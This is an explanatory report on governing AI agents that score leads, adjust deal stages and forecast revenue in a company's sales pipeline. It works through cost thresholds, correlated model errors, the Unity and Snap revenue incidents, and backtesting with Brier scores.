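# Governing AI systems that forecast and manage a company's sales pipeline

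## How a sales pipeline works and what AI agents decide in it

A sales pipeline is the set of possible sales a company is working on, each with a value, a stage and an expected closing date. Companies that sell to other businesses keep one because their sales take months, many fail, and they need to estimate revenue well before customers sign contracts. For a long time, salespeople maintained the pipeline and their managers made the estimate, with some statistical help. In the last few years, companies have begun to hand parts of both jobs to AI agents, which are systems that carry out several steps towards a goal and can act through software tools, for example by changing a customer's record. Anyone controlling such a system needs to know what it can change and how a change to one record affects the revenue figure that directors and investors see.

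### From first contact to the board

A lead is a person or company that might buy but has not yet become a deal. A deal, which sales software often calls an opportunity, is one possible sale in the pipeline. Companies record both in customer relationship management (CRM) software, a database that also holds their customer contacts. *Sales pipeline win propensity prediction* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual routine, in which a seller enters a deal, becomes its "opportunity owner", and moves it through a series of stages that show how far it has come.

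Brackwell, an invented company, sells maintenance-planning software to factories. It has 200 open deals of $100,000 each, all due to close this quarter. One began when the operations manager of a bottling plant filled in a form on Brackwell's website, which made the plant a lead. A seller called, learned that the plant had a budget and a reason to buy, and opened a deal with a value, a stage and a closing date. After a demonstration and a written proposal, the deal has a win probability of 25%, which is the estimated chance that it ends in a sale. Rezazadeh (2020) points out in *A Generalized Flow for B2B Sales Predictive Modeling* that most CRM systems let the seller type in that number.

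The forecast is the revenue that the company expects to close in the period. The basic formula multiplies each deal's value by its win probability and adds up the results:

forecast = (value₁ × probability₁) + (value₂ × probability₂) + … + (valueₙ × probabilityₙ)

For Brackwell this gives 200 × $100,000 × 0.25 = $5.0 million. The bottling plant contributes $25,000 to that total, although it will spend either $100,000 or nothing. The formula therefore makes sense only for the total, and only if the probabilities are right on average. Even then, the expected 50 wins are only an average. If the deals are independent, Brackwell will win between about 38 and 62 of them in 95% of quarters, for revenue of $3.8 million to $6.2 million. The range is wider if deals depend on the same economy or the same new product, because they then tend to be won or lost together.

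The head of sales uses the forecast to set the commit, the revenue figure that a sales leader promises to management for the period. A cautious leader may commit to less than the forecast and an ambitious one to more. Brackwell's head of sales commits to the forecast figure of $5.0 million. The finance department bases the quarter's budget on the commit, and the chief executive presents it to the board. By then, 200 separate estimates have been combined into one number, and the board cannot see how the bottling plant contributes to it.

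Human forecasts are not a high standard for AI agents to meet. In the consulting firm Bain & Company's own survey of over 1,100 executives, *More companies missing revenue targets amid AI and geopolitical volatility* (2026), 86% had expected to hit their growth targets the year before, and 42% missed them. Companies can't control all the causes. Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to sales chiefs, surveyed 210 sales chiefs and their senior colleagues early in the year, and 60% of the chiefs said that outside factors largely drove their revenue.

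### The decisions companies hand over

In October 2025, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) described what it expects AI sales agents to do. Some would decide whom to pursue, when and through which channel. Others would choose which interested buyers to engage and in what order, or write proposals and quote prices within the seller's guidelines. BCG would keep people closely involved with large accounts and let agents act more freely on small ones. BCG has a commercial interest in this vision because it sells such projects, but its list of decisions is reasonable, and each decision affects the forecast differently.

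| Decision | What the agent does | Effect on Brackwell's $5.0 million forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring and routing leads | Ranks new leads and assigns each to a seller, or to nobody | None at once; it settles which deals will exist later |
| Dropping prospects | Stops contact with a lead, or closes a deal as lost | Closing one deal removes $25,000 |
| Changing stages and closing dates | Moves a deal forward, back or into another quarter | Going from 25% to 50% adds $25,000; moving the date past the quarter's end removes $25,000 |
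| Offering discounts | Quotes a lower price | 10% off one deal removes $2,500, unless its win probability rises to about 28% |
| Producing the forecast | Sets the win probabilities and adds up the pipeline | One percentage point on every deal moves the total by $200,000 |

Companies already report some of this as routine. Jeff Santelices, who runs sales at the software firm Responsive, says in Kulp's *How the CRO job is changing in the agentic AI era* (2026) that agents there rank accounts, research who reports to whom and propose sales arguments. Salesforce sells CRM software and the agents that run in it. In the foreword to its *State of Sales* (2026), a company executive writes that Salesforce's own agents contacted 130,000 untouched leads in four months and created 3,200 opportunities, or about one for every forty leads. He doesn't say how many of these led to sales, so the figures show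 how fast agents can enlarge a pipeline but not whether revenue followed.

Some people in the trade would object to the word "delegated". Amit Bendov, chief executive of Gong, another seller of sales AI, says in VentureBeat's *Gong study* that people "rely on AI in the process of making decisions" but do not hand decisions over. This is probably true of a large contract that three managers discuss every Monday, but it is harder to defend for a list of 5,000 leads. If a seller has time to call only the top 300, the ranking determines which 4,700 are not called, even if a person is officially the decision-maker.

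### From scores to actions

Statistical scoring is at least a decade older than AI sales agents. Yan and colleagues at IBM used logistic regression, a method that turns a weighted sum of a deal's characteristics into a probability. From CRM fields, they took the deal's region, expected size, industry and product, whether the client was new, and how many days the deal had been open. They also multiplied several of these by the week of the quarter, because a deal at a given stage is less likely to close before the quarter ends if it is week 12 than if it is week 2. In the first quarter of 2014, the model ranked one large technology company's deals better than the sellers' own ratings did in six of eight regions, and worse in North America and in Central and Eastern Europe.

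Rezazadeh ran a similar comparison at a global consulting firm, using models built from many small decision trees and trained on past deals. Over three months of live use, 846 deals closed. The models had predicted 83% of the outcomes correctly and the staff 63%. When deals were weighted by contract value, the staff did slightly better, at 77% against 75%. They may have given more thought to their big deals, but Rezazadeh does not test that. A company that cares about revenue should ask for accuracy both by number of deals and by contract value.

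A scoring model of this sort computes a number from fields that somebody else filled in, and a person decides what to do about it. Microsoft's *Set of machine learning models on sales pipeline* lists the typical outputs, such as the chance that a lead qualifies or that a deal reaches the next stage. A language-model agent takes in emails and recorded calls as well as fields, and then acts on them. In what BCG calls assisted selling, the AI listens to a call, drafts the follow-up and updates the CRM. In autonomous selling, it deals with customers by itself, by email, text or voice.

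Suppose the manager at the bottling plant writes that the finance director would like to look at the proposal again in the new budget year. No field in the CRM has changed, so a scoring model still returns 25%. An agent can read the email, move the closing date into another quarter, take $25,000 out of this quarter's forecast and send a friendly reply, all within a minute. If it has understood the email, Brackwell's forecast has become more accurate. If it has misunderstood, the error is in the record and the customer has had an answer before anyone at Brackwell looks. A wrong score does no harm until somebody acts on it, and with an agent that interval can disappear. (The two also combine: an agent can call up a scoring model as one of its tools.)

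### Rules and judgment calls

Some of the decisions in the table follow from a written rule. If Brackwell sends every lead from Ohio to its Ohio seller, or forbids discounts above 10%, two competent employees will reach the same answer, and so should the agent. Other decisions are judgment calls, which no written rule settles and on which competent people could differ, such as whether to spend another month on a hesitant buyer, or whether an 8% discount would win a deal that 5% would not. A reviewer can check a rule-based decision against the rule the same day, but can check a judgment call only against its outcome some months later. One outcome proves little, because a deal with a 25% chance of closing is lost three times out of four even when the decision about it was good.

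The boundary is not always clear. Imagine that Brackwell has a rule to close a deal as lost after 60 days without a reply from the buyer. On day 58, the bottling plant's purchasing office sends a two-line message saying that it has received the proposal and will be in touch. Read literally, the message is a reply, so the 60-day count restarts and the deal stays in the forecast at 25%. One experienced manager would take the message for a polite refusal and close the deal, while another would say that purchasing offices write like this to everybody.

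Older software would have counted any incoming message as a reply. A language-model agent can interpret the message, and when it does, it is making a judgment call, even though the CRM may record only that the 60-day rule applied. It seems safest to class a decision as a judgment call whenever applying a rule depends on working out what a customer meant. Many decisions that companies describe as simple automation would then count as judgment calls.

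### Data from people whose pay depends on them

Salespeople enter much of the data in a CRM, and their commission, their standing with their manager and sometimes their jobs depend on what it shows. Most forecasting systems learn from data without this conflict of interest, such as thermometer readings or shop till records. Rezazadeh describes how sellers underrate deals to keep colleagues from competing for them, and overrate deals to relieve pressure from management.

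Rezazadeh's results are consistent with salespeople hiding good deals. When staff at the consulting firm predicted a win, they were right 82% of the time, but they had predicted only 59% of their actual wins. Caution, or too high a cut-off for what counts as a predicted win, would produce the same pattern. Rezazadeh's sample of records by salesperson includes one seller who won all 1,908 of their deals, which averaged under $4,000. These might have been small automatic renewals, or the seller might have entered deals only once they were safe. A model trained on those records would predict that this seller always wins.

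The best evidence on what incentives cost comes from *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014), which studied a leading seller of business software. The company used an accelerating commission scheme, which paid salespeople a higher rate the more they sold. Salespeople timed their deals to suit the scheme, and they agreed to markedly lower prices in quarters when they stood to gain from closing. The mispricing cost the company 6–8% of its revenue. According to The Baseline Scenario's *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014), Larkin had data on 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average deal of around $350,000 and an average discount of over 30%. For each deal, he calculated what the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later.

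An agent that learns prices and closing dates from a history like that learns the effects of salespeople's commission deadlines as well as customers' behavior. It would learn that big discounts near the end of a quarter tend to coincide with signed contracts, and if it had authority over prices, it might well keep offering them even though it earns no commission.

A company also can't assume that managers correct for all this. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents’ Behavior*, used pay data from 244 firms to study managers and salespeople, the "agents" of the title. Managers close to their own quota, the sales target on which their pay depends, had a personal reason to keep poor performers and lower those workers' targets. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13–15% of such decisions. Pressure to meet quotas seems likely to grow. BCG's *Chief Revenue Officers Entering 2027 with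 a "Do More with More" AI* (2026), a release about the firm's own survey, reports that 91% of revenue leaders expect higher quotas or productivity requirements.

Agents could make sales data more accurate. If software fills in the CRM from calls and emails, sellers have less opportunity to skew the record, and staff who work with agents ranked data accuracy as the top benefit in Salesforce's survey. But sellers can still move awkward conversations to a private phone. Agents could also make sellers' activity less useful as evidence. In *On Machine Learning towards Predictive Sales Pipeline Analytics*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues used sellers' logins and updates as a signal of which deals were alive. That works while an update takes a person some effort, but the signal means very little once an agent updates every deal every night.

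### How many companies use sales agents

Estimates of how sales teams use AI agents depend a good deal on who paid for the survey. Salesforce paid for a survey of 4,050 sales staff in 22 countries in August and September 2025, which found that 54% of sales teams used agents and another 34% expected to within two years. The most common uses were fulfilling orders, tracking how much customers use a product and preparing quotes. Of the teams with agents, 34% used them to look for new customers, or under a fifth of all teams. Across six industries, forecasting was among the top three uses only in manufacturing, and pipeline management only in professional services.

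Investment banks, which advise investors on Salesforce's shares, are much less positive about Agentforce, the company's agent product. In July 2026 KeyBanc estimated that about 23,000 of Salesforce's 150,000 customers used it, many of them still in trials. MarTech's *Salesforce’s woes underline marketing’s agentic AI problems* reports that estimate alongside an adoption figure of 34% without reconciling the two. A month later TD Cowen surveyed Salesforce's partner firms. According to Semjonova's *Salesforce Partners Are Not Seeing Agentforce ROI*, a third saw customers buying or testing Agentforce and 56% expected interest later, but none said it had driven recent bookings.

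Salesforce rejects the criticism and calls Agentforce the fastest-growing product in its history. Both sides may be right, since a product can grow very fast from nothing and still reach only one customer in seven. The banks' figures also miss some agents. Morgan explains in *Why Salesforce Customers ‘Still Aren’t Sold on Agentforce’* that Salesforce now lets customers connect an outside assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude, to the same records.

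Customers' doubts centre on data and results. KeyBanc's analysts wrote that "customers' data is not in order to do meaningful AI work". In BCG's 2025 survey of 400 American sales staff, more than four in five named inaccuracy and poor data integration as obstacles, and BCG adds that staff lose time double-checking the output. Bain & Company's *AI Won’t Transform Your Go-to-Market Until You Transform the Work* (2026), which draws on the firm's survey of 1,125 sales and marketing leaders, finds that more than 90% of commercial organisations are experimenting with AI but most have yet to see meaningful productivity gains. Companies continue partly because of pressure from above, as Gartner reports that 87% of sales leaders feel a push for AI from chief executives and boards.

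The average number of AI agents per organisation nearly tripled between February 2025 and April 2026, according to Salesforce usage data for agents of all kinds, reported by Customer Experience Dive. Actions per account grew by 31% a month, or more than fortyfold over the period. A company that decided in early 2025 what an agent could do and how much checking its staff could manage may now have many times as many actions to check.

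## Working out what a wrong decision costs

If an agent's actions can multiply fortyfold in little over a year, nobody can check them all, and a company has to decide which ones a person should check. Counting errors doesn't help much, because errors differ in cost. An agent that keeps a hopeless lead wastes some of a seller's week, while an agent that slightly overstates every deal can lead the finance department to hire people the company can't afford. The calculations needed to estimate these costs are short, and Brackwell should do them before it gives an agent any authority, because the results determine which leads the agent may drop, which revenue figure goes into the budget, and how much checking is worth paying for.

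### Whether to pursue a lead

Suppose that Brackwell spends $2,000 of sellers' time to take a lead as far as a yes or a no, and that a $100,000 sale earns $40,000 in margin before that expense. If the lead has a probability p of ending in a sale, then

expected gain from pursuing = p × $40,000 − $2,000

Dropping the lead gains and costs nothing, so pursuing it is better whenever p is above $2,000 ÷ $40,000, or 5%. A lead with a 15% chance is worth 0.15 × $40,000 − $2,000 = $4,000, so an agent that drops it costs Brackwell $4,000 in expectation. Wrongly pursuing a lead costs less. The expected loss is $1,600 for a lead with a 1% chance, and can never exceed $2,000.

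Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give the general rule for choosing between two actions. A false positive here is a lead that Brackwell pursues and that doesn't buy, and a false negative is a lead that it drops and that would have bought. The threshold is

p* = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

A false positive costs Brackwell $2,000. A false negative costs it $38,000, which is the $40,000 margin it loses minus the $2,000 of work it saves. The formula again gives 5%.

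It is easy to put $40,000 in the formula instead of $38,000. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found a mistake of this kind in the cost table published with a well-known set of German loan data. The table charged a bank for refusing a good customer but not for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. Elkan's advice is to measure every outcome from one fixed starting point, the position just before the decision:

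| | Lead would have bought | Lead would not have bought |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue | +$38,000 | −$2,000 |
| Drop | $0 | $0 |

A table like this also shows why a system with a high accuracy rate can still be expensive. If 100 leads each have a 15% chance of buying, a model that labels them all "will not buy" is right about 85 times in 100, but Brackwell would give up $400,000 of expected gain by following it. Many standard models would label the leads this way because they use a 50% cut-off unless somebody changes it. Elkan gives the opposite case, in which a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because the rare fraud costs so much more than an annoyed customer.

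The threshold also differs from lead to lead. If pursuing a lead takes $2,000 of work, a small customer who would bring $10,000 in margin is worth pursuing only if the chance of a sale is at least 20%. For a large customer who would bring $200,000, a 1% chance is enough. An agent that uses a single threshold will pursue too many small customers and drop too many large ones. If working on one lead also means not calling another with an expected value of $3,000, the real cost of the work is $5,000, and the threshold for a customer who would bring $40,000 in margin rises from 5% to 12.5%. The calculation should include this lost value when sellers have time for only 300 of 5,000 leads.

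This calculation depends on the probabilities being about right. If a model overstates them by five percentage points, a lead with a 1% chance appears as 6%, passes the cut-off and loses Brackwell $1,600. Ling and Sheng avoid this problem by searching past cases for the cut-off that would have cost least, which requires only that the model rank leads in the right order. But a CRM holds outcomes only for leads that somebody pursued. To find out what its dropped leads were worth, Brackwell would have to pursue a few that the model would drop and treat the expense as the cost of that information.

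### Which revenue figure to plan on

A decision about one lead puts a few thousand dollars at stake, but the whole company plans around the forecast. Brackwell's $5.0 million is an average outcome, which is a sensible basis for a budget if forecasting a dollar too much does as much harm as forecasting a dollar too little. Forecasting too much usually does more harm, because the company has already hired people and signed contracts when revenue falls short. When revenue beats the plan, the company pays overtime and keeps some customers waiting. Suppose each dollar of over-forecast costs Brackwell $0.40 and each dollar of under-forecast costs it $0.10.

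To find the best planning figure, start low and raise it one dollar at a time. Let F be the probability that revenue ends up below the figure. The extra dollar costs $0.40 if revenue falls short, which has probability F, and saves $0.10 if it doesn't, which has probability 1 − F. Raising the figure pays as long as

$0.10 × (1 − F) > $0.40 × F

The two sides are equal when F = 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.40) = 0.20. In general,

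F = cost of under-forecast ÷ (cost of under-forecast + cost of over-forecast)

Brackwell should therefore plan on the 20th percentile, the revenue it will fail to reach in one quarter out of five. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is $100,000 × √(0.25 × 0.75), or about $43,300, for a single deal. For 200 independent deals it is √200 times as much, or about $612,000. The 20th percentile of a bell-shaped distribution is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so the planning figure is about $4.48 million, or 45 wins instead of 50. With these costs, errors in either direction lose Brackwell an average of about $122,000 a quarter if it budgets on the mean, and about $86,000 if it budgets on $4.48 million.

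*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) traces the rule to textbooks of the 1960s. *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* (2021) applies it to stock, where economists call it the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. If each dollar of shortage cost Brackwell $0.40 and each dollar of surplus cost $0.10, the same arithmetic would give the 80th percentile, about $5.52 million. Two departments can reasonably want different numbers from the same forecast, so it seems best for the system to supply the whole range of outcomes and for each department to take its own percentile. Otherwise the agent may lower the figure, the head of sales may lower it again, and finance may then take the 20th percentile of the result.

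Gneiting shows that a poor forecaster can outscore a good one when nobody specifies which number the forecast should give. He simulated three forecasters of a volatile asset price. A statistician knew how the price was generated and always gave the true average, an optimist said 5 every day, and a pessimist said 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist beat the statistician narrowly on absolute error and by a wide margin on percentage error. The optimist won when the error was divided by the forecast instead of the outcome. The statistician came first only on squared error. Gneiting cites three surveys of businesses, from 1995 to 2007, in which percentage error was the most common measure, used by 44–52% of respondents. A company that tunes a forecasting agent to that measure is likely to get low forecasts, and may mistake them for prudent ones.

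The $4.48 million also depends on the deals being independent. If the outcomes of any two deals have a correlation of just 0.02, the variance of the total is almost five times as large (1 + 199 × 0.02). The standard deviation grows to about $1.37 million and the 20th percentile falls to roughly $3.85 million. Companies tend to give ranges that are too narrow. For *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) collected 18,060 forecasts of the next quarter's sales from 6,594 mostly small American firms and paid the firms for accuracy. In the survey waves that also asked for a range, 39% of results fell outside the firm's own best and worst cases.

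### One model's error and twenty people's errors

Brackwell has 20 salespeople with ten deals each. Suppose that every one of them misjudges the win probabilities of their own deals by five percentage points, some too high and some too low, independently of each other. One seller's error then moves the forecast by 10 × $100,000 × 0.05 = $50,000. The errors partly cancel in the total, and the typical size of what remains is

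√20 × $50,000 ≈ $224,000

Now let one model score all 200 deals and overstate every win probability by five points. The forecast is too high by

200 × $100,000 × 0.05 = $1.0 million

The model is no worse than a salesperson on any single deal, but its total error is about four and a half times as large because its errors don't cancel across deals. Even with perfect probabilities, luck would leave a typical miss of $612,000. The sellers' errors raise that only to about $652,000, which would be almost impossible to distinguish from luck, while the model's error raises it to about $1.17 million. To match these 20 sellers on the total, a single model would have to keep its shared error to about 1.1 points.

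When many decision-makers rely on one system, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the theory Kleinberg and Raghavan set out in 2021, that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each person who uses it and still give worse results overall than noisy, independent judges. That literature mostly concerns many companies buying the same software, but a company that replaces 20 sellers' estimates with one model's creates the same situation internally.

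Buying a second or third model helps less than one might hope, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. In a simulated job market, 20 employers each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, whereas almost none would have missed out if the rankings had been independent. Sales leads face a similar risk, because a salesperson may notice a buyer whom a colleague overlooks, but not if both follow the same score.

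Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested forecasting itself, with 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Metaculus. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters Spiro cites earlier work that puts the figure between 0.1 and 0.3. If n judges each contribute an error of typical size s, and any two of their errors have a correlation of r, the typical total is s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r)). For Brackwell this gives:

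| Who estimates the 200 deals | Correlation of errors | Typical error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20 salespeople | 0 | $224,000 |
| 20 salespeople | 0.1 | $381,000 |
| 20 salespeople | 0.3 | $579,000 |
| Three models, averaged | 0.77 | $920,000 |
| One model | – | $1.0 million |

The row for three models is probably too pessimistic. Spiro subtracts the outcome from each forecast, so two forecasters who are surprised by the same event appear to share an error even if they reasoned differently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related objection that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard, and that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on how much agreement one expected. Spiro's models are also several generations old, and none of the questions concerned a sales deal. Still, all three models leaned towards "yes" by 7 to 14 points, more than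 the five points assumed for Brackwell, and a model with that leaning would forecast too many sales.

Defenders of a single model can reasonably reply that salespeople's errors aren't independent either. Sellers at one company hear the same speeches, sell the same product and fear the same quota. In *The Hidden Cost of Salesperson Trust Overestimation*, Mangus, Jones and colleagues cite research suggesting that 70% of salespeople who sell to businesses overestimate how much customers trust them. Spiro thinks the models' biases came from people, because human forecasts from before ChatGPT went wrong on similar topics. That comparison covers only five categories of question, however.

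Suppose Brackwell's sellers share three points of optimism and also have independent errors of four points. Each seller's typical error is still five points, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. But the shared optimism adds $600,000 to the forecast, which raises the typical total error from $224,000 to $626,000. A single model would be more accurate than these sellers if its shared error were below about 3.1 points, which is a much easier target.

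It is hard to tell whether real sales teams are more like the first case or the second. The firms that Bloom and colleagues studied overestimated their sales by 16% on average, but this common optimism accounted for less than 5% of the squared error. The rest was random or particular to each firm. This suggests that errors largely cancel across firms, but not necessarily among salespeople in the same firm, because the study compared firms with each other and the forecaster was usually the owner. Among firms that answered at least eight times, a lasting firm-specific bias explained about 30% of the variation in errors. If such a bias comes from a company's habits, all its salespeople may share it, and averaging their forecasts would not remove it. Beeler, Hochstein and colleagues (2020), in *Examining salesperson versus sales manager evaluation of customer opportunities*, found notable differences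 between the biases of salespeople and those of sales managers at a large medical products company, so a manager's review may add some independent judgement.

Brackwell can answer the question by comparing each seller's past estimates with results. It would also be sensible to keep collecting sellers' estimates for a while after a model takes over, because they are the company's only independent source. One advantage of the model is that once testing has found a shared error, a single correction removes it from all 200 deals, whereas 20 sellers with different biases need 20 corrections.

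### How one wrong record spreads

The research firm Forrester argues that mistakes in revenue systems "don't stay local". A wrongly classified lead distorts the count of qualified leads, a wrong deal stage distorts the forecast, and an invented buying signal leads sellers to pursue the wrong customers. Forrester gives no data to support this opinion, but the financial effects are easy to trace in Brackwell's accounts.

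Suppose the agent mistakes polite emails for firm interest and raises the chance of winning 40 deals from 25% to 50%. Each change adds $25,000 to the forecast, which rises from $5.0 million to $6.0 million. The head of sales commits to $6.0 million. Finance expects ten more customers and approves four extra installers, who cost $50,000 each in their first quarter, including recruitment. (A company that sold machines would also order parts for ten more.) By week ten, sales are on course for $5.0 million and the head of sales needs to close the gap. Eighty deals are still open, and the agent receives permission to offer all of them 10% off. About 20 of those customers would have bought at full price, so Brackwell gives away 20 × $10,000 = $200,000.

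With the $200,000 for installers, the misread emails have cost $400,000, or $0.40 for each dollar of over-forecast. A company can use this kind of calculation to set the figure in its planning rule. The discounts might win some extra deals, but a 10% discount cuts the margin on a sale from $40,000 to $30,000, so the win rate on those deals must rise from 25% to 33% before Brackwell earns as much as it would have without the discount. A rise to 28% would restore the revenue but leave the company worse off. The discounted deals also stay in the CRM, where they will be used to train the next model.

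Some evidence suggests that forecasts affect spending in this way. In one wave of the survey by Bloom and colleagues, 76% of firms ranked forecasting among the top three factors in at least one decision about working hours, staff, materials, advertising or capital spending. Firms that had been too optimistic in earlier rounds employed more people, both at the time and later. Bloom and colleagues read this as a sign of misallocated labour, though they allow that optimistic owners may work harder. Either way, Brackwell will still be paying the four installers next quarter, even if it quickly corrects the deal stage that led it to hire them.

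### What bad data cost Unity

The fullest public account of such a chain comes from Unity's advertising business in 2022. Unity makes software for building video games and also places advertisements in them. Its Audience Pinpointer tool used machine learning to estimate what a player was worth to an advertiser when a game requested an ad. The tool had grown quickly after Apple restricted tracking of iPhone users, so more and more of Unity's revenue depended on the accuracy of these estimates.

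Unity's chief executive, John Riccitiello, told investors in the company's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022) that a fault in the platform had made Pinpointer less accurate. He also said that Unity had lost the value of part of its training data, partly because it had taken in bad data from a large customer. The division that includes advertising had a strong January and then slowed sharply in February and March. The slowdown didn't show in Unity's total revenue, which reached $320 million, at the top of the range it had promised, because the business that sells design tools did better than expected.

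Unity estimated the damage at about $110 million for the year, or roughly 8% of the revenue it then expected, with about 60% of that falling in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. The estimate covered the recovery as well as the bad predictions. Unity had to rebuild the data, retrain the model, and then wait for customers to increase their spending again. Several features that should have brought in revenue came late because engineers were working on the repair instead of new products. Unity cut its forecast of annual growth from as much as 36% to between 22% and 28%. Riccitiello said "we built more for growth and less for resiliency", and the company promised monitoring, alerts and recovery systems.

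Unity's revenue didn't recover on schedule after the company repaired its data. Unity reported second-quarter revenue of $297.0 million, slightly better than its lowered forecast. But on the August call, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *(U) 2022 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2022), Unity cut its annual forecast again, from $1.35–1.425 billion to $1.3–1.35 billion, even though it said it had fixed the data problem. It blamed the economy and the difficulty of predicting when customers' spending would turn. Unity reported that revenue grew by 13% in the third quarter, compared with 36% at the start of the year. Unity (2023) gave a total of $1.39 billion for 2022, above its forecast. That total is a poor measure of the recovery because it probably includes some revenue from ironSource, another advertising company, with which Unity had expected to complete a merger in the fourth quarter.

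The $110 million is Unity's own estimate, and outsiders cannot cleanly separate it from the effects of that year's weaker economy. Unity said in May 2022 that the problem was mostly internal and the market was healthy. Unity kept the business going, unlike Zillow, which had closed its house-buying arm six months earlier after losing confidence in its price forecasts. Investors sued Unity in July 2022, claiming it had hidden the tool's deficiencies. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, the court dismissed the case for good in March 2025 and entered judgment for the defendants that April.

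A case from 2025 shows how much the kind of error matters. A change to the advertising auction at Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, let some campaigns win at far lower prices than before. Snap (2025) told analysts that growth in advertising revenue fell from about 9% in the first quarter to about 1% in April, and had largely recovered by the end of May, after engineers reversed the change. Snap did not put a dollar figure on the mistake. It also named the earlier date of Ramadan and new rules on small parcels as causes, and its finance chief said that so many simultaneous changes had made the source of the problem hard to isolate. EMARKETER's *Snap's ad glitch highlights monetization challenges* (2025) reports that Snap's shares fell more than 16% in after-hours trading.

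To estimate the cost of an error, a company should multiply the loss per week by the number of weeks until revenue recovers, which may be long after somebody fixes the fault. Snap could switch off its faulty pricing change, but Unity's model had learned from bad data, and recovery took quarters instead of weeks. Similarly, if Brackwell's agent offers discounts that are too large, a new limit stops the loss the same day, except on offers already made. If the agent fills the CRM with wrong stages for three months and a model then trains on them, Brackwell has to find and correct the bad records, retrain the model and revise every plan that used its forecasts.

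## Testing the forecast before relying on it

Brackwell can find many such faults before they do any harm, because it already knows how several years of deals ended. It can run a backtest, which means giving the agent the records of an old quarter as they stood then, asking for a forecast, and comparing that with the revenue that came in. If the agent beats both a simple rule and the sales team, it can go into shadow mode, a trial in which staff record its decisions but do not act on them. After that, Brackwell can decide what to use the forecast for. None of these steps is technically difficult, but a careless company can get a misleadingly good result at any of them.

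### Error, bias, calibration and the Brier score

Forecast error is the forecast minus the actual revenue. Suppose that over four quarters Brackwell's forecasts were $0.6 million too high, $0.4 million too low, $0.9 million too high and $0.5 million too high. The average error, ignoring plus and minus signs, is $0.6 million. Bias is the average with the signs kept, here $0.4 million too high. Brackwell can correct a steady bias by subtracting it from the forecast, but it needs a better forecast or a bigger reserve to deal with the rest of the error.

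These two measures use only totals, so they can miss errors on individual deals that cancel out. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. For example, Brackwell should win about a quarter of the deals given a 25% chance. To check calibration, an analyst groups past deals by their stated probability and counts the wins in each group. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast may not help a seller choose whom to call. If Brackwell wins a quarter of its deals, a forecaster who gives every deal 25% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't identify which deals are more likely to be won.

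The Brier score measures calibration and the ability to tell good deals from bad ones together. It counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and lower scores are better:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A deal given a 40% chance scores 0.36 if Brackwell wins it and 0.16 if Brackwell loses it. If the true chance of winning is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q × (1 − q). The forecaster can affect only the first term, so it gets the lowest expected score by stating the true chance. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Brier introduced the score in 1950, and Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it into separate parts for calibration, telling cases apart and uncertainty.

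Suppose that Brackwell wins 40 of 100 promising deals and 10 of 100 weaker ones. Three forecasters would score as follows:

| Forecaster | Promising deals | Weaker deals | Revenue forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | 25% | 25% | $5.0 million | 0.1875 |
| Model A | 40% | 10% | $5.0 million | 0.1650 |
| Model B | 45% | 15% | $6.0 million | 0.1675 |

Model B scores almost as well as Model A and much better than the flat rate, although its forecast is $1.0 million too high. The excess comes from the five-point error in Brackwell's earlier calculation. Squaring reduces that error to 0.0025 per deal, but the revenue total includes the full error on all 200 deals. A company that chose its model by Brier score alone could easily choose Model B, so it needs to check bias separately.

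Brier scores from different sets of deals are not comparable. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* quotes a score of 0.096 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at predicting public events. If one lead in twenty buys, a rule that gives every lead a 5% chance of buying gets a better (lower) score of 0.0475 without using any information about individual leads.

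### Records as they stood on the day

Staff keep editing CRM records after they know the outcome. When a bottling plant signs, for example, the seller corrects the deal's value to the contract price and fills in the name of the finance director who approved it. Sellers don't make these updates when a buyer refuses. A model trained on the finished records would learn that deals with a named finance director close, and it would score very well in a backtest. It would be useless on open deals, where that field is mostly empty.

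The remedy is to give the model only the data that the CRM held on each test date, such as the first Monday of a quarter. This is easy with nightly copies. Without them, Brackwell has to rebuild the old records from the CRM's change log, leave out every field that it can't rebuild, and start saving copies now. Storage costs little. The bigger drawbacks are the lost fields and a wait of perhaps a year for a usable history.

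The model also has to be trained on earlier deals and tested on later ones. Rezazadeh calculated past win rates for each deal's salesperson, customer and location from all the closed deals, added them to the deal's inputs, and then split the deals at random into training and test sets. Each deal's own result therefore helped to produce its inputs, and for a customer with only one deal, the win rate was the result. Weighted by contract value, the models' accuracy in this test was 90%, against 74% for the staff, but this lead disappeared in live use. This leak of results into the inputs is a likely cause but not a proven one, because accuracy by number of deals fell only from 85% to 83%, and a few large contracts can greatly change the value-weighted figure.

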